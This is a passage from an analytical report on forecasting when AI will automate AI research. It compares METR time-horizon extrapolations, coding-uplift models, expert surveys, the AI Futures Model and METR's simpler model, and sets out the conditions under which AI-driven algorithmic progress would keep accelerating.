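| 4 hours | 74% | 1.8 | 74% | 1.8 |
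| 8 hours | 30% | 11 | 52% | 3.8 |
| 16 hours | 12% | 69 | 36% | 7.7 |
| 32 hours | 4.9% | 420 | 25% | 16 |
| 64 hours | 2.0% | 2,600 | 17% | 33 |
| 128 hours | 0.8% | 16,000 | 12% | 67 |

The projections therefore depend heavily on k, which Tadepalli estimated from just 15 tasks longer than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, so the last three rows are extrapolations.

The estimate of k also changes with the cut-off. It is 0.73 when tasks longer than two hours are included and 0.52 when tasks longer than one hour are. If lengths followed a power law down to one hour, the three estimates should be similar. The power law may only start at around four hours. The test set may also have too few very long tasks, because timing people on them is expensive. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and Tadepalli leaves out the other 26. Real research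 includes projects that take months, so the true k is probably lower than 1.31. The highest estimate, 1.87, comes from open-source developers whom METR had asked for tasks of two hours or less, so it is weak evidence about long ones.

### Does length measure difficulty?

The second weak point is the assumption that longer tasks are harder. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI completing very large software projects when the result is easy and inexpensive to check. Yet METR's researchers found none of the tests that AI designed for them useful. AI can therefore write a program that would take a person weeks but fail at a much shorter task that requires judgement.

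Suppose that 70% of research is easy to check and follows Tadepalli's formula with k = 1.31, and that AI can't do any of the rest. At a horizon of 128 hours, people would still do 31% of the work instead of 0.8%, and the maximum speed-up would be 11-fold instead of 16,000-fold.

METR's own tasks are mostly of the easier kind, with automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. METR rates them on 16 kinds of "messiness", and according to Tadepalli the average task has 3.2 of these and none has more than 8.

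A task's length also depends on how researchers divide the work. They could split a three-month project into sixty one-day tasks, each within AI's time horizon. But choosing those tasks and combining the results would also be a task, and perhaps the hardest one.

One can check the formula against Anthropic's inventory of its own research. In early 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. With METR's mix of tasks, the formula gives an automated share of 82% if k is 1.31 and 58% if k is 0.52, but Anthropic reported that AI led less than 1% of the work in February. Some of this gap is to be expected, because a company wouldn't put AI in charge of tasks that it fails half the time, and handing over work takes a while.

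Tadepalli's main results use only the rate at which the human share shrinks, so an error in the level matters less. But the rate doesn't fit very well either. Between February and August, the share of work that people led fell by about a quarter, from 99% to 74%. At the recent pace of horizon growth, the formula predicts a fall of 39% with the low exponent and 72% with the main one. This test isn't decisive, because the power law applies only to long tasks and Anthropic may not have reached that part of the curve.

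### How fast horizons are growing

In METR's original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. On the January 2026 version of the test, it has doubled every 131 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 107 to 161 days). *METR Time Horizons* (2026) describes this as roughly tenfold growth a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of computing budgets. Growth would also slow without larger training runs, since Tadepalli attributes only 46% of it to better algorithms and the rest to more training compute.

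METR's November 2026 update found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. Its title describes them as "getting harder to measure". For example, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the Opus 4.6 estimate. By then the best models could complete nearly all of the test's tasks, so a few long tasks determined the result, and the human completion times for many of those were guesses.

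Such guesses can be far off. *weirdml time horizons* applies the method to a different set of machine learning tasks, using an AI model's estimates of human working time. Recalibrating the model's estimates to the author's own for three tasks made the horizons 3 to 8 times shorter. With a doubling time of 131 days, an error of that size shifts a forecast by 7 to 13 months, but if the error is constant, the growth rate stays the same.

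The required success rate matters about as much. Tadepalli cites a model by Toby Ord in which AI has a constant chance of failing for each hour a task would take a human. In that model, the 80% success horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Waiting for 80% reliability instead of 50% would delay automation by 7 months, and waiting for 99% would delay it by more than two years.

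Reliability on real work may be much worse than this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons based on METR's test with data that OpenAI and Google released about work inside the companies. By Naam's numbers, the internal horizons at 80% success were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and the test-based horizons for the same models were 33 and 41 times as long.

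These ratios probably exaggerate the problem, because Naam estimated the test-based horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and because some real requests are impossible for anyone to fulfil. If a fifth of requests of every length were impossible, no AI could have an 80% horizon. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. This is more worrying for Tadepalli's method, which depends on the growth rate. The data cover only four months at one company, but they come from actual research.

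In the conversion, a task within the horizon counts as automated regardless of what the AI costs. Tadepalli's model accounts for cost separately, through the amount of AI labour that a given number of chips can supply.

### Extending the automated share directly

Instead of using time horizons, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, extrapolate Anthropic's more detailed data on levels of automation. They predict that by late 2027 AI will be good enough for a company to prefer it to an all-human team of the best researchers.

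The projected date for AI doing all research tasks depends on the curve drawn through the two published totals, under 1% in February and 26% in August. Taking the first as 1%, a straight line reaches 100% in early 2028. An exponential curve reaches it in November 2026, but nobody believes that happened. A logistic curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, reaches 99% in the middle of 2027. Economists often use logistic curves to model the spread of a technology, but that doesn't show that the last few percent of research tasks will be automated as quickly as the first few.

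### Extrapolating uplift

The AI Futures Project used to forecast coding automation from time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) now give more weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They do so partly because nobody knows what time horizon full automation requires. Requiring a horizon of one year instead of one month adds about 15 months to the forecast if horizons keep growing at their recent pace.

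Their simplest model has three parameters. It assumes that uplift minus one, which is the gain from AI, grows exponentially:

U = 1 + (U₀ − 1) · 2^(t/d)

Here U₀ is the present uplift, t is the time from now and d is the time in which the gain doubles. The forecast date is when U reaches a target, U*, which takes

t = d · log₂[(U* − 1)/(U₀ − 1)]

The target is an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a target uplift of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months for the gain, which is uplift minus 1. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so these estimates put the Automated Coder in May 2028.

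The table shows how the date changes with the first two inputs.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Gain doubles every 5 months | Gain doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The top of the range from METR's second developer study is an uplift of 1.2, though selection effects probably biased the study's estimates downwards. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4. Choosing between these two values moves the projected date by 20 months. The target matters much less, since raising it from 20 to 32, the value implied by the AI Futures Project's full model, delays the date by less than four months.

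The doubling time is the least certain input. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this to about 3.5 months because the second survey concerned Mythos Preview, which was ahead of the company's usual trend. Kokotajlo raises it to 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who think progress has been slower.

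Subtracting one makes the calculation very sensitive to the first survey. If the true uplift at the time of that survey was 1.1, the raw doubling time would be 1.4 months, and if it was 1.5, it would be 2.7 months. The two surveys also aren't very comparable. The first figure is the median answer from 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, while the second is a geometric mean from a later poll. Someone who starts from 1.2 because they distrust staff's estimates of their own productivity has little reason to accept a doubling time from the same surveys.

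Uplift has an advantage over time horizons because it covers everything engineers do, including work that no test measures. It also accounts for unreliable AI, as long as people remember to subtract the time they spend on failed attempts and checking. But it leaves out the cost of the chips, which the engineers don't pay for.

Coding is also only part of research, so even a 20-fold uplift would less than double the output of someone who spends half the week coding. Lifland and colleagues' November update therefore also extrapolates the uplift that staff report for all their labour. This extrapolation predicts an AI that can replace researchers, not just programmers, in mid-2028. They think that assuming exponential growth may be too cautious, but that the self-reports may be too optimistic.

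The AI Futures Project found that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, and took this as mildly encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admit that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

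### Asking experts

In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) questioned 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The main question was whether AI would progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did from 2018 to 2024. METR measured progress in *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a model is trained with twice as much computing power as an earlier one and its algorithms are twice as efficient, its effective compute is four times as large.

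The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%.

The overall chance of an acceleration can't be lower than the chance of the test result multiplied by the chance of an acceleration given that result. A superforecaster who put the chance of an acceleration at 8% overall and 18% given the result must therefore have thought the result at most 44% likely. An expert whose answer didn't change either expected the result anyway or thought it would make little difference. Medians from different people don't have to follow this rule, but the same reasoning explains why RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, made little difference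 to either group's answers. Many of them already expected AI to beat people on it by 2027.

Although the deadline hasn't passed, METR has provided the first evidence. Its main estimate for Anthropic is a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025. If that were the average for the first year of the two-year period, the second year would have to run at 4.1 times the old pace for the whole period to average threefold. That would be difficult, though Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year. On this evidence, 8% looks too low, and even 20% may be too low.

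The acceleration also came in a different order from that in METR's question. AI helped nearly double the pace at one company while agents were still failing at open-ended research, as they did in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. Forecasters waiting for AI to succeed at month-long projects would have missed the early part of the speed-up.

Individual forecasters have also recently underestimated the pace of AI progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up overall progress at least 1.7-fold, the speedup implied by METR's estimate. But the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*,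 was too fast. By August, the group judged that actual progress was at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

The pilot had only eight experts, which is a serious limitation. Only one had a doctorate in computer science, some seem to have understood the definitions differently, and their answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. The pilot also relied on each expert to account for reliability, cost and untested tasks in their answers, so a reader can't tell which of these factors explains a low answer.

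The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. One round asked about AI research and development, alongside company valuations and hiring. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact on society over the previous nine months. Such broad forecasts are hard to use in a task model. It would be more useful to ask when AI will do each research task more cheaply than a person, including the cost of checking its work. The questions could come from Epoch AI's list of research tasks, and the answers would give a projected automated share for each year, including tasks that no test covers.

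## Two complete forecasting models of AI research

Extrapolating time horizons or uplift leaves out how AI speeds up its own development. To include this, forecasters have to combine an automation curve, a formula for research effort and a law of motion, and recalculate all three at every step. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does this with 33 parameters, and METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) does it with 8. METR's model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so comparing them helps show which details affect the forecast.

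### One step of the AI Futures Model

Each step starts with effective compute, F = A·T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the computing power used for training. In the AI Futures Model, F determines how many coding tasks AI can do and how good its research taste is.

Suppose F is high enough for AI to do half the coding tasks. As in the earlier example, the laboratory has 100 people, here all programmers, and AI labour equal to another 1,900 programmers. Within a task, human and AI labour add up. Once AI can do a task, its productivity at that task keeps rising as a power of F.

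The model combines tasks using a CES function with θ = −2, so σ is 1/3. This is lower than Jones's 0.5 or Davidson's 2/3, which makes the bottlenecks stronger. Once the programmers have moved to the other half of the tasks, coding labour is again an average of 3,800 and 200, which here is 282, a 2.8-fold increase.

The model raises coding labour to a power of about 0.5 because a hundred programmers get less done in a day than one programmer does in a hundred days. This reduces the 2.8-fold increase to 1.7-fold. The exponent works like λ but applies only to coding.

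Research effort then combines coding labour (G), experiment compute (E) and research taste (Q):

R = Q · [γ·(E^0.65)^θ + (1−γ)·(G^0.5)^θ]^(1/θ)

Here θ is about −0.155, so σ is about 0.87, near the bottom of the range that Davidson finds plausible. Coding labour can't raise research effort indefinitely, but the limit may be high. The forecasters' 90% range for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour runs from 2-fold to 201-fold. If the speed-up is 20-fold, about the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, γ is 0.63. The 1.7-fold increase in coding then raises R by 21%.

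Taste multiplies the rest of the formula because a laboratory that chooses better experiments learns more from each one. If AI's taste is as good as the median researcher's, it raises the laboratory's average taste by about 12%. Together with the faster coding, that makes R 1.35 times as high as it would be without AI.

The step ends with the usual law of motion, Ȧ = R·A^(1−β), with β at about 0.32 in Lifland's median case. If A would have risen by 10% this month without AI, it now rises by 13.5%. The laboratory also adds training chips, so F rises further. In the next step, AI can do more of the coding and has better taste, but ideas are 4% harder to find.

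### Buying more chips

The forecasters choose the future supply of chips in advance, as an input. The laboratory divides its chips in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. One objection is that a company with fast-growing revenue could buy more chips or take some from its customers.

In the example, doubling experiment compute raises R by 32%, which is more than the laboratory gains from having AI do half of the coding. But a company can move chips from serving customers to research only once. By Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, diverting all the computing power that served Anthropic's customers would have raised the company's R&D compute by only two thirds and cost it most of its income.

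The objection is stronger for new chips. The model leaves out the way better AI earns money that pays for more computing power, which *GATE* includes. Lifland and colleagues also said in August 2026 that they hadn't updated the projected inputs since December, even though Halstead had come to expect more spending on AI. Fixed proportions are a smaller problem. They probably make the model understate progress a little, because a real laboratory would move chips to wherever they were most useful.

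### Anchoring the automation curve

The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of F. Two points determine where the curve lies:

- **Today's uplift.** The forecasters' median estimate in December 2025 was that AI helped as much as having 1.8 times as many programmers. With σ = 1/3 and plenty of AI labour, this requires an automated share of about 32%.
- **Full automation.** The curve reaches 100% at the level of F where the Automated Coder arrives. In this version of the model, that means an AI that, using 5% of the company's chips, gets as much coding done as the company's programmers would without any AI.

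A logistic curve that levels off at 100% never reaches it, so the forecasters use one that levels off at 105% and crosses 100% at a definite point. With these two anchors, AI does about 79% of coding tasks when it is halfway to the Automated Coder on a logarithmic scale. Automating the last fifth of the tasks therefore takes as much progress as automating the half before it.

The forecasters position the second anchor using METR's time horizons. They first run their model with human researchers only, to work out how much effective compute there was when each AI model came out. They use this to find how the time horizon rises with F, then extend the relationship to the horizon they think an Automated Coder needs.

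The forecasters' guesses for this horizon have ranged from about 3 to about 125 years of human work. They also expect each doubling to be easier than the last, because AI should eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite. Suppose the horizon starts at five hours and takes 5.5 months to double, which was Lifland's median estimate.

| Required horizon | Every doubling takes 5.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
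|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 4.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 125 years | 7.2 years | 3.7 years |

In the full model, METR found that changing only this assumption about doublings could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The model's biggest weakness is that it extrapolates from a single benchmark, especially because none of the benchmark's tasks is close to three years long.

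Another problem with the argument for faster doublings is that it concerns how the measure behaves as AI improves, and does not imply that AI will improve sooner. Even if the horizon becomes infinite at a certain level of capability, AI still has to reach that level. The forecasters answer that a very long horizon would be direct evidence that AI could replace programmers. That is reasonable if the required horizon is right, but someone who expects the measure to rise steeply should be less confident that any particular value along the way marks full automation. Such doubts are part of the reason the group later turned to uplift.

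### How the model represents research taste

The forecasters measure AI's taste on a scale based on differences between people. They estimate that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. That percentile is 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and the model assumes that each standard deviation multiplies the value by the same factor, about 1.53.

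AI moves up this scale as F rises. The forecasters estimated the speed of this movement from how quickly AI has passed through the human range at other skills. In Lifland's median case, each doubling of F makes AI's choices 19% more valuable. Researchers with worse taste than the AI follow its choices, while the rest keep making their own. The laboratory's taste is the average across its researchers, with those who follow the AI counted as having the AI's taste.

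| AI's taste compared with the median researcher | Value per experiment AI chooses | Increase in the laboratory's average taste |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below | 0.66 | 2% |
| Equal | 1 | 12% |
| 1 above | 1.53 | 46% |
| 2 above | 2.3 | 2.1-fold |
| 3.1 above (the best in a thousand) | 3.7 | 3.4-fold |
| 9 above | 45 | 41-fold |

AI with below-average taste is almost useless in this model, while AI with better taste than everyone raises research effort in proportion to its taste. The last row is the most speculative. A survey of 12 people gave some support for equal steps within the human range, but nobody knows whether an AI nine standard deviations above the median would find ideas 45 times as valuable. The model includes an eventual limit on taste.

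Taking a simple average is also questionable, because a few senior researchers often set the direction for a whole laboratory. If everyone already follows the best person's choices, an AI with median taste adds nothing, and it starts to contribute only when its taste is better than that person's.

Another objection is that taste comes from experience. Researchers learn which experiments are worth running by running them, and this knowledge goes out of date as models grow and methods change. In the AI Futures Model, taste depends on F but not on how many experiments the laboratory has done. If taste also depended on experiments, faster coding would improve it by letting researchers try more things, but the shortage of chips would limit taste as well as the number of experiments. Once AI does most of the coding, the shortage would probably matter more, so the model may overestimate taste.

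The test results suggest the opposite error, at least for experiments that give quick feedback. With Kokotajlo's parameters from December 2025, AI would reach the taste of a median AI company researcher in about May 2030, by which time it would have increased coding labour roughly 100-fold. But *TasteVal* found that in 2026 Opus 5.5 already chose experiments better than the best experts did. In August, after seeing early results from a different taste evaluation, Lifland raised the advantage of top researchers from 3.7 to 4 and assumed that AI's taste improves about 10% faster. These changes are small compared with the gap of more than three years between the forecast and the *TasteVal* result. However, neither evaluation covers the choice of a long-term research direction, the part of taste that matters most once AI runs a laboratory.

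### The December 2025 forecasts

The forecasters run the model many times with parameters drawn from their ranges, then adjust the result for what they think it leaves out. The table gives Lifland's figures. "Superintelligence" here means AI that is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Lifland's forecast | Model | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for the Automated Coder | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
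| Chance of superintelligence within 1 year of the Automated Coder | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of superintelligence within 3 years of the Automated Coder | 43% | 60% |

Lifland moved the first date later, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and training data might run short. The model has no separate input for data and in effect treats it as improving along with algorithms. Lifland made the later stages faster because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

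Kokotajlo used the same equations with different parameters. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was December 2030, and Lifland's was January 2035. The four-year gap between the forecasts of two people who built the model together shows how much the results depend on judgement. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the parameters are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

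Even so, writing down the equations exposed a serious mistake in the group's earlier work. In the model behind *AI 2027*, β was effectively zero before full coding automation, so if AI doubled the speed of research, algorithms improved twice as fast indefinitely. Correcting this, and assuming that early AI speeds up research less, moved the forecast date for full coding automation about two years later. New parameter values, slower growth in staff and chips, and the addition of experiment compute each added about another year. The total shift was as much as five years, although Lifland and colleagues have since made their forecasts much earlier again.

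### METR's eight-parameter model

METR doesn't separate coding from research taste or use time horizons. A single automated share, a, covers all AI research tasks. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, and AI is so fast at the others that they never hold anything up. In the notation used here, the whole model is

Ȧ = (L/(1−a))^α · K^ζ · A^(1−β)

a/(1−a) = (F/F₅₀)^v

where K is computing power, F = A·K is effective compute, and F₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half of the tasks. The exponents α and ζ give the returns to labour and computing power. The second line is a logistic curve written as odds: if AI does 75% of the tasks, a/(1−a) is 3, and it rises as a power v of effective compute.

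For the laboratory with 100 people and a = 50%, L/(1−a) is 200, so labour doubles. METR's ranges imply that α is between about 0.1 and 0.35. If α is 0.21, in the middle of that range, research speeds up by 16%. A then rises a little faster, F rises with it, and the next step begins with a slightly higher automated share.

A hand calculation comes close to METR's forecast. METR put the automated share in January 2026 at between 25% and 50%, a labour uplift of 1.33 to 2. If the share was 37.5%, the odds were 0.6. At 99% they are 99, so they have to rise 165-fold. The middle of METR's range for 1/v is 2.85, so effective compute has to rise by a factor of 165^2.85, or about two million. Algorithms were improving 5-fold a year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. At that pace, AI would do 99% of the research in the autumn of 2031.

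The full model's median date for more than 99% automation is late 2032, partly because METR expects growth in staff and chips to slow after 2029. In most simulations, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035, and algorithmic efficiency reaches 1,000 to 10 million times its own.

Automation accounts for little of that research output. METR's projections imply that computing power grows roughly 1,000-fold between 2026 and 2035. With ζ at 0.69, in the middle of its range, this multiplies research output by more than 100. Raising the automated share from 50% to 99% multiplies output by only 2.3, and hiring multiplies it by less than 2. METR also finds that growth in computing power has a larger effect on research output than growth in labour.

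### Why the forecasts differ

The table compares the two models' main assumptions. Where METR gives a range, its simulations draw from the whole range.

| Assumption | AI Futures Model | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between tasks (σ) | 1/3, coding only | 0, all research |
| Substitution between labour and computing power (σ) | about 0.87 | 1 |
| Idea difficulty (β) | about 0.32 | 0.3 to 1 |
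| Can AI do every task? | yes | no |
| Research taste | a separate multiplier | none |
| Main basis for the automation curve | time horizons and uplift | uplift and guesses about its growth |

The first two rows largely cancel out, although they look important. The next table shows how much research speeds up at a given automated share, with experiment compute fixed, taste unchanged and AI labour abundant. It uses the same middle values as the examples above.

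| Automated share | Labour uplift, AI Futures Model | Research speed-up | Labour uplift, METR | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 32 | 1.8 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 2.9 | 100 | 2.6 |
| 99.9% | 32,000 | 4.4 | 1,000 | 4.3 |

The AI Futures Model produces far more labour than METR's model but then discounts it more heavily. The two models also have similar uncertainty. At 99% automation, the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 5.5 across the AI Futures Project's range for unlimited coding labour, and from 1.6 to 5.0 across METR's range for α.

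METR chose σ = 1 for labour and computing power partly because the value hardly matters over the period in question, when METR expects the ratio between them to change by only 10- to 100-fold. Lifland favoured a value below 1 because σ = 1 implies that infinite chips would produce infinite progress, even with a fixed staff. The value of σ matters more in the AI Futures Model, because AI eventually does all the coding and labour can then outgrow computing power by a much larger factor.

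Research taste makes a much bigger difference. In the AI Futures Model, AI with the taste of the best human researcher multiplies research effort by 3.4, more than automating 99% of coding does. Its taste keeps improving after that, whereas the gains from automating coding reach a ceiling. In 38% of Lifland's simulations, better taste alone would be enough to make each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last. METR's model includes nothing comparable, and because AI never does quite all the work, the remaining human tasks always slow progress. The model therefore forecasts when AI takes over nearly all research, and METR warns that progress afterwards could be faster than it predicts.

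Idea difficulty, β, also matters more than it seems to. Once algorithms have improved 1,000-fold, a given percentage improvement takes about 9 times as much research effort as at the start if β is 0.32, and about 90 times as much if β is 0.65, the middle of METR's range. METR finds that its forecast date depends most on β and the speed of automation, v.

### What the extra detail buys

The short model is easier to check, but its parameters are no better founded. METR built it in about 15 hours and describes the parameters as educated guesses, taken from other forecasting models and from asking around. METR also based its projections for chips after 2030 on those of the AI Futures Model. Both models predict extensive automation by the early 2030s, but for these reasons their agreement is only weak confirmation of that forecast.

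Having fewer parameters can also make a forecast look too certain. METR draws each parameter independently from a range with hard limits, so no simulation can have a β of 1.2, for example. One of the AI Futures forecasters found the short model implausibly confident that 99% automation would arrive before 2040, and Kwa, who wrote METR's note, agreed that a forecast that considered everything would be less certain. Kwa has since used an exponent of 0.55 for the effect of labour on research. At that value, 99% automation speeds up research almost 13-fold instead of 2.6-fold, although part of the difference may arise because α also accounts for effort wasted when people work in parallel.

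The short model fits Anthropic's task inventory, its first real test, poorly. AI led less than 1% of the company's research in February 2026, far below METR's range of 25% to 50% for January, partly because METR's share includes help with tasks that people still lead. The difference in the rate of change is harder to explain. The odds of AI leading Anthropic's research rose at least 35-fold between February and August, from 1:99 to 26:74, while the middle of METR's ranges implies a rise of about 1.6-fold in six months. Automation would have to slow sharply to return to the model's path.

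The AI Futures Model would not have predicted this either, but its detail makes it easier to see what went wrong. If AI turns out to have excellent taste while it still needs human programmers, a forecaster can change the taste parameters without changing the coding curve. In METR's model, the forecaster can only adjust a single automated share. METR, however, thinks early research taste is much like the planning that coding already requires. If so, the AI Futures Model's separate coding and taste stages may create a delay that won't exist in practice.

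A detailed model can also include steps that take time. The original AI Futures Model assumed that a new algorithm would improve AI immediately, with no need to train a new model first. Lifland and colleagues added training runs in August 2026, which made very fast acceleration less likely in the model. This change also lets them estimate the effects of government limits on the computing power available for AI development.

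## When AI-assisted research keeps accelerating

AI can speed up research without causing it to keep accelerating. Suppose a new AI system doubles a laboratory's research effort and then never improves. Algorithms improve twice as fast at first, but progress slows as ideas get harder to find. In a *self-sustaining acceleration*, every improvement in the algorithms improves the AI researchers enough to outweigh the growing difficulty. Progress then keeps getting faster even if the laboratory adds no staff or chips.

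METR estimated in October 2026 that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. A single large gain or the start of a self-sustaining acceleration could explain that estimate equally well.

Even full automation doesn't guarantee that research will keep accelerating. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it might not if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or if some other input runs short. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help. Even if Clark is right, each successor could take longer to build than the last.

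### The condition under full automation

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start from AI that already does all the research. In the simplest version, research effort then rises in proportion to the technology level A, because algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips do twice as much research. Replacing R with A in the law of motion gives a growth rate of

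Ȧ/A = δ′ · A^(λ−β)

where δ′ is a new constant. The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, which means that the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. Each doubling of research effort then buys more than one doubling of A, and so more than pays for the next doubling of effort.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate the initial jump in speed and any later acceleration separately. They expect full automation to make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and give roughly a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump, at least for a while.

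If, for example, algorithms used to become three times as efficient every year, A doubled about every seven and a half months. An eightfold speed-up cuts the time for the first doubling to about one month. The table shows what happens next if λ is 1 and nothing else slows progress.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time until A has risen 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | about 1,500 years |
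| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 2.5 months |

At the old pace, a 1,000-fold improvement would have taken about six years. Even with r at 0.8, when progress slows from the first month, the laboratory achieves it in a third of the time. The difference between 0.8 and 1.2 matters much more for larger improvements. A millionfold improvement takes 8 months if r is 1.2 and nearly 14 years if it is 0.8.

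When r is above 1, the formula predicts that A becomes infinite within a finite time. Nobody expects that to happen literally, and Davidson and Houlden treat how far software is from its limits as another unknown. A self-sustaining acceleration that lasted only a few doublings would still be a large event.

### Estimates of r

Tadepalli collects the published estimates. The ranges aren't all the same kind of interval, and Tadepalli calculated the chess range from a standard error.

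| Source | r | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | | 1 to 4 | speed of software progress in different fields, compared with growth in research inputs |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | computer vision |
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | computer vision |
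| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | mainly the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance |

Most of these estimates use the rule that, under steady growth, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. Davidson and Houlden start from this kind of evidence, then adjust it for shortages of computing power and for AI getting smarter over time.

The estimate of r depends on whose effort is counted. Tadepalli estimates that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance falls about 2.5-fold each year, while staff at the leading companies grow about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first growth rate by the second, both in logarithms, gives an r of 1.07. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, and using that rate instead gives an r of 4.4. If experiment compute also counts as an input, research effort has grown faster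 than staff numbers, and r falls to 0.8.

A company's algorithms draw on outside research as well as its own, so the growth rates alone can't settle which count is right.

 

All of these estimates also come from years when people did nearly all the research. Using them for the future means assuming that AI researchers will run into diminishing returns at the same rate as people.

### How strong the loop is now

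Eth and Davidson's condition applies only once AI does everything. Cunningham and colleagues want a test that works today, while people still do much of the research. They multiply three quantities:

r × (rise in research effort per point of AI capability) × (points of capability per rise in A) > 1

The second and third quantities describe the loop in which better algorithms produce a more capable model, which then adds to research effort. If AI already did all the research, and effort rose in proportion to A, these two quantities would multiply to 1 and the condition would simplify to r > 1.

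They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and fill in the numbers as follows:

- **Returns to research.** Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and research inputs also roughly triple, so r is 1.
- **Capability from algorithms.** Across many models, doubling training compute goes with a rise of about 4.5 points on the index. They assume that doubling A has the same effect. In the formula this appears as 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of A.
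- **Research effort from capability.** They have almost no direct evidence here, so they solve for the value that would be needed.

When r is 1, the laboratory keeps its pace if research effort doubles with each doubling of A. A doubling of A adds 4.5 points, so each point must raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%, with continuous compounding. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research effort by 15%.

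To estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. At that time, AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The product of the three quantities is then 0.56, so each doubling of A raises research effort by about 48%, but it needs to rise by 100%.

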